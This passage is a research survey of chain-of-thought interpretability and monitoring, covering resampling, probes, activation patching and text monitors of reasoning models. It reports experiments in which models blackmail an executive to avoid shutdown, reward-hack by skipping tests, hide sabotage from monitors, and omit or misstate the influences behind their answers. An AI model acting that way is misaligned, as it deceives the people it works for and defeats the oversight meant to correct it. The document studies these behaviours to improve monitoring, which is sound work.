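D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model reaches the correct one in 80% of rollouts with the sentence and 30% without it. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

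By this measure, plans and expressions of uncertainty mattered more than facts and calculations. The same was true of R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in four bits and the leading zero doesn't count. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of rollouts that reached the correct answer fell steadily. In sentence 13 the model suggested converting the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this turning point, because sentence 13 proposes a calculation without doing any of it.

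Rollouts can also show how one sentence leads to another. In an incorrect solution to a problem about page numbers, the model calculated a difference of 89. Keeping that sentence made the model 24 percentage points more likely to remark that the difference seemed large. That remark made it 32 percentage points more likely to go through its steps again.

The team then looked for signs of important sentences inside the model. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and each assign their own weights to earlier positions. Bogdan and colleagues averaged these weights for every pair of sentences at least four apart and looked for "receiver heads", whose weights concentrate on a few sentences. Heads that did this on one half of the problems tended to do it on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). The 16 most concentrated heads mostly favoured the same sentences, with an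 average correlation of 0.60, but randomly chosen heads also had a correlation of 0.45.

Receiver heads concentrated on plans, uncertainty and self-checking. To test whether the model's performance depends on these heads, the team disabled 512 of its 1,920 heads on a separate set of 32 problems. Disabling the heads with the most concentrated attention reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, while disabling other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37%. With 256 heads disabled, accuracy was 49% and 53% respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. Receiver heads therefore probably matter somewhat more than other heads, but the difference became clear only when the team disabled over a quarter of the model's attention heads.

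In their last method, they kept the text fixed, blocked all later tokens from attending to one chosen sentence in any layer, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. Blocking is meant to isolate a sentence's direct effects, whereas resampling also captures effects that pass through other sentences. In the binary problem, blocking linked the decision to recheck the answer of 20 (sentence 12) to the point where the model noticed a discrepancy (sentence 43) and to its explanation of the mistake (sentence 66). But during training, a model never encounters a sentence it can't attend to, so the changes in its predictions may be partly an artefact of the blocking.

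The methods agreed only loosely about individual sentences. The rank correlation between receiver-head attention and a sentence's effect on later sentences in the rollouts was 0.22. Between blocking and resampling it was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these figures substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and the rollouts are noisy. Still, with correlations this low, researchers who each relied on a different method would often choose different sentences. The methods also give different results for self-checking, which gets a lot of attention from receiver heads but has little effect on the final answer. This may be because checks tend to come late, when the answer is mostly settled, and the researchers acknowledge that position also influences the receiver-head scores. The evidence for plans and uncertainty is stronger,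 because both resampling and attention point to them in two models.

### Why one chain is not enough

If a researcher runs the same prompt again, the model writes a different chain. A detailed account of one chain may therefore describe reasoning that the model rarely produces. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should study the whole distribution of chains. Researchers cannot list every possible chain, but they can fix the beginning of one and sample many endings.

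They applied this to a well-known test in which a model acts as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. For each of four open models, including the full-sized DeepSeek-R1-0528, they took 20 chains that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts for every sentence. Some of the chains contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take for the motive.

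Removing such a sentence once is a poor test, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled each time the idea returned, and they call the number of rounds needed to get rid of it the sentence's resilience. They then measured importance using only chains in which the idea never came back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than any other type. Their importance was roughly 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a change of two to four percentage points for an outcome that happens half of the time. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had rated all types of sentence about equally, so the differences became clear only when ideas were removed for good.

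This is good evidence that the written statements did not drive the decision. It is weaker evidence about the model's motives, as Macar and colleagues recognise, because a concern for survival could influence the computation without appearing in the text.

They also tested how much the source of an inserted sentence matters. At the five most important positions in each chain, they inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different chain. All three kinds had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. The researchers then had the model generate many next sentences at the same positions and picked ones with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

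The immediate effects differed less. In the text just after the insertion, handwritten sentences changed the model's plan 65% of the time and the model's own sentences 67%, although the handwritten ones more often had no effect at all (25% against 11%). A model seems to often respond to a sentence it didn't write and then return to its earlier course. Experiments that insert handwritten text can therefore underestimate how much a model depends on its chain of thought.

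The random draw that blocks gradients is useful here. After a given beginning, chance alone decides which of several likely sentences the model writes next, so comparing what follows each of them is like running a randomised trial. Every version of the text is also one that the model could have produced. A single forward pass has no such variation, because the same input always gives the same activations. Researchers therefore have to impose a change from outside and hope that the model still behaves normally. DeepMind's team similarly argues that the probability of a right answer, given the chain so far, is often the best quantity to study. Researchers can estimate it by counting how often sampled continuations reach the right answer, without tracing anything through the layers.

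Macar and colleagues used the same approach to find out how an unmentioned hint affects a model's answer. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of the chain into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, generating 100 continuations each time.

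The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as researchers copied more of the chain. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, and hinted models wrote "Wait" 30% less often. Such a chain may contain no single false sentence, but the method can still measure how far the text has drifted at each point.

### What resampling costs

Macar and colleagues name computational cost as the main limitation of their approach. Consider a chain of 10,000 tokens with 200 sentences. Rollouts that start near the beginning are almost as long as the whole chain and those that start near the end are short, so they average about 5,000 tokens. With 100 rollouts per sentence, the total is 200 × 100 × 5,000, or 100 million tokens, which is 10,000 times the length of the original. (The rollouts that keep one sentence are the same ones that replace the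 next, so each sentence needs only one new set.)

By the same arithmetic, *Thought Anchors* needed about 30 million tokens per chain, or about 600 million for all 20. For comparison, running million-entry dictionaries on all 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier illustration took only ten times as much computation as running the model.

The computation needed for resampling also grows quickly with length. A chain that is twice as long has twice as many sentences to test, and each rollout is twice as long, so the total is four times as large. A model with 1 trillion parameters that answers in 1,000 tokens uses the same amount of computation per answer as a model with 100 billion that answers in 10,000. At 50 tokens per sentence, resampling takes 1,000 times that amount for the large model and 10,000 times for the small one, so replacing size with longer reasoning makes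 this analysis take ten times as much computation.

Even 100 rollouts give fairly rough estimates. If the model succeeds about half the time, the difference between two groups of 100 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The filter for meaning increases this error by discarding some rollouts. Halving the error would require four times as many rollouts.

*token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples*, an informal experiment on a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, saved computation by using only 20 samples per position, and reports errors of about 15 points. It also saved computation by sampling every 100 tokens first, then looking at individual tokens only in the most interesting places. For a chain of 10,000 tokens, the first search takes about 10 million tokens, while testing every token would take a billion. The search can miss a brief but important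 change between two sampled positions, although a change that lasts for many tokens should show up even with so few samples.

Macar and colleagues took another approach to studying how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. For each combination of CV and name, they generated 500 chains and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped each CV's sentences into 32 clusters by meaning and averaged the effects within each cluster. This takes five times as many rollouts as resampling 100 times from each sentence of a single chain of the same length, but it describes the model's general behaviour on the prompt. Sentences calling the applicant overqualified, for example, were among those that most often led to a rejection.

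The names suggested different genders and ethnicities, but the chains almost never mention either as a reason. In a separate statistical analysis of eight CVs, differences in which kinds of sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of the applicant's apparent ethnicity and gender on the decision. The result was statistically significant for only five of the CVs. Simple correlations would have been misleading. For example, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" comes before a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect, because the earlier text has already settled the decision.

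Other researchers have tried to summarise large collections of chains as maps. They generated 1,000 chains per prompt, mostly with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and merged steps that meant the same thing. A typical chain of 316 tokens became a path through 33 steps, and the map was 35 times smaller than the original text. The map could use the start of a new chain to predict the chance of a correct answer about as well as Gemini 3 Pro did with 20 complete chains as examples. Neither was very accurate, and some simpler methods did worse than guessing 50% every time. On the binary-digits problem from *Thought Anchors*, the maps showed that the model had two main strategies and often switched between them several times in one chain. Analysing a single chain can't show whether the switches it contains are typical.

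### Following activations across many steps

Resampling shows which sentences matter but not what the model computes when it writes them. Two projects from 2026 studied a model's internals across an entire chain of thought.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, extended activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 simple word problems, once with an example that encouraged the model to write out its steps and once with an example that gave only the answer. They then copied each attention head's output at each token of the written reasoning into the answer-only run, at the point where the model was about to answer.

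No single head made much difference. Dura and colleagues grouped the results by part of speech to reduce noise, picked the three most effective heads for each group and inserted all of them together. This moved the model's predictions closer to those it made after written reasoning. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random numbers didn't produce the improvement. When the team disabled one set of selected heads, accuracy with written reasoning fell from 65.6% to zero. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced it to 37.5%.

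The heads are not specific to chains of thought, however. Disabling them also reduced accuracy on bare equations from 34.4% to 9.4%, so they probably support arithmetic in general. The test used only 32 problems, so each one changes accuracy by about three percentage points. The method also inserts everything at the final answer, which shows what information from the chain could help there, but not how one written step led to the next. Each token position took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor, so a chain of 10,000 tokens would take about three and a half days, even for this model with half a billion parameters.

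In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations show which reasoning steps the model needs. They studied five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, using only problems that the models usually got wrong without reasoning. They deleted steps one by one as long as the model could still reach the correct answer in at least four of five attempts and assigned reasonable probability to the remaining text.

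The order of deletion matters, because removing one step can make another indispensable. Nikankin and colleagues compared three ways to choose the order. The first used gradients to measure how strongly each step influenced the probabilities of later steps. These gradients avoid the sampling problem because they treat the text as already written. This method left 18% to 31% of the steps, depending on the model and dataset. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the text and ranked the steps, 31% to 43% remained. Deleting steps in random order left 22% to 33%, which was fewer than Gemini's ranking left in every case and only slightly more than the gradients left in most. But the random method considered every step for deletion and took longer, while the other two first narrowed down the candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the rankings.

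The team then trained probes to predict from a step's activations whether the gradient method had kept or removed that step. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini scored no more than 60%, even with the preceding text. This comparison favours the probes because Gemini had no labelled examples to learn from, but text classifiers trained on the same labels also did worse than the probes. A step's activations depend only on that step and the text before it, so the information the probes detect is present before the model writes the later steps that use that step.

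It is less clear whether the probes detect something about the model's own plans, because a probe trained on one model's activations predicted the important steps in another model's chains about equally well. The activations may instead reflect which steps any capable model would identify as important when processing the text.

Nikankin and colleagues could not sort the important steps by function, and the probes' predictions had little to do with sentence type. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Thought Anchors* that plans matter most because the two projects define importance differently. Nikankin and colleagues delete a step to see whether the answer depends on it, while *Thought Anchors* uses resampling to find which sentences led the model to take a particular direction. For example, once a model has converted a number to decimal, deleting the sentence that proposed the conversion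 won't change the answer, but without that sentence the model might never have done the conversion.

Probes take little compute to run, so they could still reduce the amount of resampling needed. If they could reliably pick out the quarter of the sentences most worth testing, the 100 million tokens in the earlier example would fall to 25 million. Someone would first have to train them on labels from resampling, because probes trained on labels from deletion would probably miss many of the turning points.

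### Text as state

All of these methods depend on some view of what the written reasoning is. In *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues argue that researchers should treat it as state in the programming sense, not as an explanation. A program's state contains only what the program needs to continue, unlike a log, which records what the program has done.

On this view, a model can write "I need to reconsider this approach" without reconsidering anything. The phrase may serve some other function in later forward passes. A possible example is the hesitation words that Hu and colleagues traced partly to formatting tokens.

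Levy and colleagues call for research on how models encode this state, including whether the encoding stays the same across problems. They also allow that language may be a special case. Training on an enormous amount of ordinary text may incline models to use words in their usual senses even when later training doesn't require it.

Resampling fits this view well, because it measures how a sentence affects the rest of the chain, whether or not the sentence is a true account of anything. But when Bogdan and colleagues interpret the results, they still use the English meaning of sentences to decide whether a replacement counts as different and to label a sentence as a plan. If a model uses some words in a private way, two sentences that look equivalent to a reader could have different effects. Researchers could check this with the many rollouts they already have in which the model replaced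 a sentence with a close paraphrase. If ordinary meaning is what matters, the final answers should be distributed in the same way as before.

### How far the methods reach

Most of this evidence comes from small models and mathematics. *Thought Anchors* covers ten problems and two distilled models. Nikankin and colleagues studied no model larger than 20 billion parameters, and Dura and colleagues used a model that isn't trained for long reasoning. Mathematics is convenient because software can check each problem's single correct answer, but a planning sentence may matter less in a task without clear alternative routes. *Thought Branches* covers larger models and decisions about blackmail and hiring, but its experiments mostly concern a few specific prompts, and it describes itself as a proof of concept.

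Access is a bigger obstacle for the most capable models. Resampling requires the complete chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from any point in it. Closed laboratories often hide the raw text. OpenAI, for example, has shown users summaries of its models' reasoning since o1. Outside researchers can't resample from a summary, because the model continues from the raw text. The companies' staff can resample the full chain, but outsiders can check that work only with the companies' cooperation.

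Restarting a chain partway through is harder in practice with agents, because their chains include the results of actions, such as running a program or sending a message. To restart an agent from step 40, a researcher has to restore its files and everything else it had changed by then, separately for each of the 100 rollouts. This is manageable in a simulation but often impossible with records from real use.

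DeepMind's team nevertheless calls the problem highly tractable. The team helped to supervise both *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches*, so its judgement is not independent, but it has a specific reason for optimism. Sentences in a chain of thought are intermediate results between the prompt and the answer, much as activations are between the input and output of a forward pass. Researchers already know how to study activations by changing one part and observing the effect. They might be able to use resampling to narrow thousands of forward passes down to a few important ones, then study those with dictionaries, probes and circuits.

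That second stage has hardly begun, and the team says it doesn't yet know how to reverse-engineer its own mathematics example. In the binary-digits case, resampling identified sentence 13 as the turning point and the attention methods showed which later sentences were connected, but neither identified the features that led the model to suggest converting the number to decimal. Even a complete circuit for that forward pass could explain only how likely the suggestion was, because the model sometimes writes something else after the same twelve sentences.

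## 2025 to early 2026: chain-of-thought monitoring as a substitute for internal analysis

During 2025, many safety researchers began to use a model's chain of thought as an explanation of its behavior, rather than as something to be explained through resampling or activation patching. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second language model reads the text and flags signs of cheating or harmful plans. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) suggests that this may be one of the few tools people will have for overseeing superhuman models. If it works well enough, developers could do much of their safety work without looking at activations.

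Researchers in other areas were already treating chains of thought as a way to interpret models. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them did this. The counts were 16 of 42 among papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 among papers on autonomous systems.

The paper objects to this practice. An explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. A monitor only needs text with enough evidence to reveal what the model is doing, even if the text leaves out some of the causes. Researchers call this property monitorability.

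### Why the text might be enough

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations set out the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). A model must use the text for any computation that needs more consecutive steps than one forward pass allows. The most serious harms, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights to another server, probably require planning of that length. Because models learn from human writing, they tend to use words in their ordinary senses, so people can read what they write.

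Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that each step of this argument could fail. A model could give words private meanings. Some harmful actions may need little reasoning. Even on a hard task, a model might write out the innocent part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part within its forward passes.

They therefore distinguish between necessity, where a model can't complete the task without writing out its reasoning, and propensity, where it could manage without the text but tends to write it anyway. A change in training could remove a propensity without reducing the model's ability to do the task, so harmless-looking text is weak evidence of safety when the model didn't need to write it.

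Chains of thought may also be somewhat candid, because developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer. The chain of thought, like the model's activations, can then contain things that the model would lose reward for telling a user.

Korbak and colleagues don't estimate how much compute monitoring takes, but the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier illustration allows a rough comparison. Suppose that model writes a 10,000-token chain of thought and a 7-billion-parameter monitor reads it.

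| Method | Computation, relative to writing the chain |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | About 0.0000001 |
| Text monitor with 7 billion parameters | 0.1 |
| Million-entry dictionary on one layer | 0.12 |
| Million-entry dictionaries on all 80 layers | 10 |
| Resampling every sentence 100 times | 10,000 |

Reading the text takes about as much computation as running one dictionary, and running a probe takes far less than either. Text monitoring saves more in preparation than in use. Training the 80 dictionaries took about 8 × 10²² operations, enough for the small monitor to read 570 million such chains, and it left 84 million entries to label. A text monitor needs only written instructions instead of the labelled examples a probe requires, and it can report kinds of misbehaviour that nobody listed in advance.

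### Monitors that see the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reported how well chain-of-thought monitoring worked at OpenAI. The researchers monitored a reasoning model, the company's most advanced at the time, while it trained on programming tasks. The model had to add features to software so that it passed a set of automatic tests. It found two ways to pass without doing the work. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Both tricks spread to nearly every task.

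The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model. One version received everything the agent did and wrote, and the other received only its actions and final output. The team identified which attempts had involved cheating by searching the code for the two tricks, which were easy to recognise in hindsight.

The monitor caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the actions and 95% when it also saw the reasoning. The share caught rose from 40% to 93% for the early exit and from 80% to 97% for the skipped tests. Precision, the share of flagged attempts that contained one of the two tricks, was about the same, at 81% without the reasoning and 77% with it. These precision figures understate the monitor's accuracy, because it also flagged other kinds of cheating that the search didn't count.

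These are good results for a simple prompt and a weaker model, but they cover only two blatant tricks that people already knew about. The monitor also caught rarer tricks, such as reading the expected answers out of the test files. The researchers had found few that it missed, though they had not yet searched systematically. Ending a program early takes only one line of code, so the model probably didn't need to write down its plan. Much of the monitor's advantage may therefore have come from the model's propensity to write its plan down anyway.

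METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a test of less obvious behaviour. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave agents a software task and an unrelated side task as a proxy for sabotage. METR described only the main task to the monitor and set the threshold for suspicion so that the monitor would flag 5% of innocent runs.

When GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average without seeing its reasoning and 80% with it. The reasoning made less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, but monitors also caught Claude very often without it, so there was less room to improve. The best monitors mostly missed runs in which the agent did nearly all of the side task in its reasoning and then wrote a short answer to a file, which left almost nothing suspicious in its actions.

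METR also found that more capable monitors caught agents more often, and that more capable agents were harder to catch. It calls these results early because they come from six main tasks and nine side tasks, and because nobody had trained the agents for this kind of test.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

Both experiments examined what models wrote down. In April 2025, Anthropic reported how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. Researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

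When a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For hints presented as answers obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Anthropic then trained Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems so that it would rely more on its reasoning. The rate of mentions rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but further training didn't raise it above 28% on either.

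Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, and models tended to omit hints more often on harder questions. A harder question doesn't make the hint harder to use, because a model can adopt a professor's answer without any working and never has to write about it. Anthropic noted that its questions didn't require written reasoning. These results may therefore be consistent with the argument from necessity, by which hard problems force models to reveal more.

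In August 2025, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* tested the argument with harder hints. It used 131 hints of varying difficulty, including one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR paired the hints with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. It also measured how confidently each model could work out each hint without writing anything, which is close to a direct measure of whether the model needed written reasoning to use the hint.

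METR examined 21,272 chains of thought involving clues that models couldn't use without written reasoning. Only three plausibly contained neither a mention of the clue nor the steps for solving it, and METR thought even those could be labelling errors.

METR's results differ from Anthropic's partly because METR used a looser definition of faithfulness. It counted a chain of thought as faithful if it contained every major step, even if the model gave a false account of where the numbers came from, such as having seen them in a dream. Under Anthropic's stricter definition, models were unreliable even with complex clues. METR also needed an unusual prompt to make models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

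METR's other result depends less on definitions. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and a model's chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had solved the problem honestly. o3 caught 99.3% of the chains that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. It caught about 99% even when the clue was so easy that the model needed no written reasoning to use it. o3 could detect use of the clue from a chain that didn't mention it, probably because an answer without a derivation looks suspicious.

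A false-alarm rate of 3.8% could still be a burden in ordinary use. If one chain in 1,000 involved cheating, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor like this can still be useful when the response to an alarm is minor, such as having the model try again.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the hint test more fundamentally, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The earlier resampling results fit this view, since an unmentioned hint influenced many small choices without making any one sentence false. But an accurate account may still omit the fact a monitor needs.

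The exact percentages may also be unreliable. Researchers who later repeated Anthropic's test on thirty models couldn't reproduce its figures for R1. When two versions of Claude scored the same transcripts for faithfulness, the older version gave much lower scores. But all thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

If monitors depend on the text of the chain of thought, shorter reasoning should give them less information. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes having a language model grade chains of thought for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning behind the output.

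Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used these grades to measure the effect of shortening reasoning to save money. They graded legibility and coverage from 0 to 4 and took the geometric mean, so a perfectly legible chain with a coverage of 1 would score only 2. They trained gpt-oss-120b to reach correct answers in fewer tokens. After 200 training steps, its average score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on graduate-level science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. The reasoning remained mostly readable but left out some information a monitor might need.

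Longer reasoning isn't always easier to monitor, however. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can raise monitorability even when training doesn't target it, probably because the model comes to use a narrower set of reasoning patterns. Allowing longer reasoning during training sometimes reduced this benefit, even when the model performed better. Monitorability was also consistently lower on harder tasks. The argument from necessity implies only that some of the computation must appear in the text, and a monitor may still miss the relevant part of a long, complicated chain.

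Some chains of thought may also contribute less than they appear to. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that one laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. In another experiment, rows of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. Models that researchers merely prompt to write dots don't benefit, but the result shows that text can help a model without meaning anything to a reader.

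A model could also make monitoring harder if it could shape its reasoning at will. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, tests this ability. OpenAI made more than 13,000 tasks by combining problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Thirteen reasoning models followed the instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Often a model noted in its reasoning that it was breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

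Parameter scaling and inference scaling had opposite effects on how well models could control their reasoning. In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control, although the effect weakened at the largest sizes. The same models had less control when they reasoned for longer. In one model with 7 billion parameters, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. On this measure, a developer who improves a model through longer reasoning rather than more parameters makes it harder for the model to manipulate its reasoning text.

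OpenAI doesn't know why models have so little control over their written reasoning, or whether that will change. Writing in lowercase is also only a proxy for evading a monitor. A model that can do more within each forward pass might not need to manipulate its text, because it could leave steps out. Korbak and colleagues expected fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models improved, and by autumn 2026 frontier models were writing down less of their reasoning.

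### Checking the text against the activations

In the hint experiments, researchers infer what influenced a model by changing its prompt. White-box methods let them look for the influence directly. In 2025, interpretability researchers built attribution graphs for three short arithmetic responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

In one example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, which matched what it had written. In the other two, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. In one of these, it claimed to have used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The graph showed a guess, with no sign of a calculation.

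In the remaining example, the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The model had to multiply a cosine by 5, and it wrote 0.8 for the cosine. The graph showed that the model got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. Suppressing the features involved made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers suggested different answers, the model wrote steps that led to those answers, whereas in the square-root problem it still computed the root correctly.

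However, the researchers already suspected what they would find in the graphs, and the graphs couldn't explain why the model paid attention to the user's suggestion. The researchers also couldn't rule out that their method had missed a real calculation behind the guess.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) asked the broader question of whether models already have the answer before they begin to write. If they do, the written steps could be an explanation added afterwards. The researchers used artificial problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", which the models solved by writing out B = 5 and then A = 6. They trained a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable on 10,000 examples, then tested whether it could predict the variable's value on 2,000 new ones.

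Before Qwen2.5-7B started writing, the best probe could read A's value only 17.9% of the time and B's 50.5%. During the written steps, accuracy rose to 97% for A and 100% for B. Nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The team also added an unnecessary variable to some problems, and the probes never read its value well, which suggests that the model did not compute it.

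Kudo and colleagues tested which activations affected the answer by copying some from one problem into the model's run on another. When they replaced activations at the written steps, the model often gave the other problem's answer, and the most recent steps had the largest effect. Replacing activations at the question had little effect.

This is direct evidence that text can carry a computation, but in a setting designed to need it. The problems used single digits, the models were not trained for long reasoning, and linear probes can miss a value that the model stores in a more complicated form. The researchers also kept the written steps fixed when they replaced activations, so they could test whether the answer depended on the steps, but not whether the model's activations on the question had determined which steps it would write. Kudo and colleagues cite other experiments in which probes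 could read the answer before the reasoning began. Those used questions that a model could answer from general knowledge, without written reasoning.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran a similar test with dictionary features in two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They copied a few features from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. This made the answer significantly more likely in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one. Other researchers found that such interventions can change which mechanism the model uses, so the results of all these experiments may not apply to undisturbed runs.

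### Training for monitorability

The usual advice to developers is not to train the chain of thought directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that they publish monitorability evaluations and, all else being equal, avoid training reasoning to "look nice". Baker and colleagues found that such training can teach a model to write reasoning that conceals its intent. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that this can happen even when developers train only on outputs.

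Developers don't always follow this advice. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally shown the reasoning to scoring models during some of its reinforcement learning. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presents evidence that the mistake did not damage monitorability.

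Anwar and colleagues instead trained models to be more monitorable, without showing them a monitor that they could learn to fool. Their method rewards reasoning that makes the output easier to predict. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt x. If chain z leads to output o, its reward is

(1/|o|) × [ log p(o | x, z) − log( average of p(o | x, zₖ) over all the chains zₖ ) ]

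where |o| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.3 after each of the others. The average is 0.45, so the expression in brackets is log 2, or about 0.69. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would reveal nothing that the prompt didn't.

The method ignores differences among the most informative quarter of chains, so that training improves the least informative ones. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs tend to follow a given chain. Without that penalty, the model could earn reward by inventing a private code. An earlier paper from the same group, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, explains why a high reward can't guarantee successful monitoring. The reasoning has to share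 information with the output, but the monitor must also be able to extract that information and judge it correctly.

In the shortened version of gpt-oss-120b, this training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80% of the savings in tokens. It recovered only 24% on competition mathematics, which wasn't in the training data. In a smaller model that cheated on programming tests without revealing it, the training raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%.

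The smaller model also cheated less, in 27% of attempts, down from 86%. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which the model does the same thing but explains it, from replacement, in which it starts doing something else. Replacement accounted for most of the rise in honest solutions. Replacement is welcome when the new behaviour is better, but the training doesn't specifically favour good behaviour.

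Anwar and colleagues also measured whether the reasoning affected the answer. Before monitorability training, only 42% of gpt-oss-120b's chains on the science questions contained a passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. The training raised this to at most 46%, an increase within the margin of error, and made the chains up to 62% longer. This measure could miss chains in which many passages each had a small effect. Still, the improvement in what monitors could read from the text was clearer than any increase in the text's influence on the answer.

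*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which is to train models to state how something in the prompt, such as a hint, affected them. All three of its training methods generally improved scores on twelve tasks, by amounts that depended on the model and the monitor. One method uses a language model's judgements of the reasoning as a reward, which is close to what the Frontier Model Forum advises against. Graders can't tell from the reports whether higher scores mean that models had become more honest about their reasons or had learned what a good report looks like.

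### What the text can't replace

Text monitors are already a practical alternative to dictionaries for detecting misbehaviour across millions of conversations. Probes are a stronger competitor to text monitors than dictionaries are. Anwar and colleagues compared how well text monitors and probes could predict, from an unfinished chain of thought, whether R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would give an unsafe response. The table gives each method's balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50%) before and after monitorability training.

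| Test set | GPT-4.1-nano reads the text | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reads the text | Linear probe reads activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

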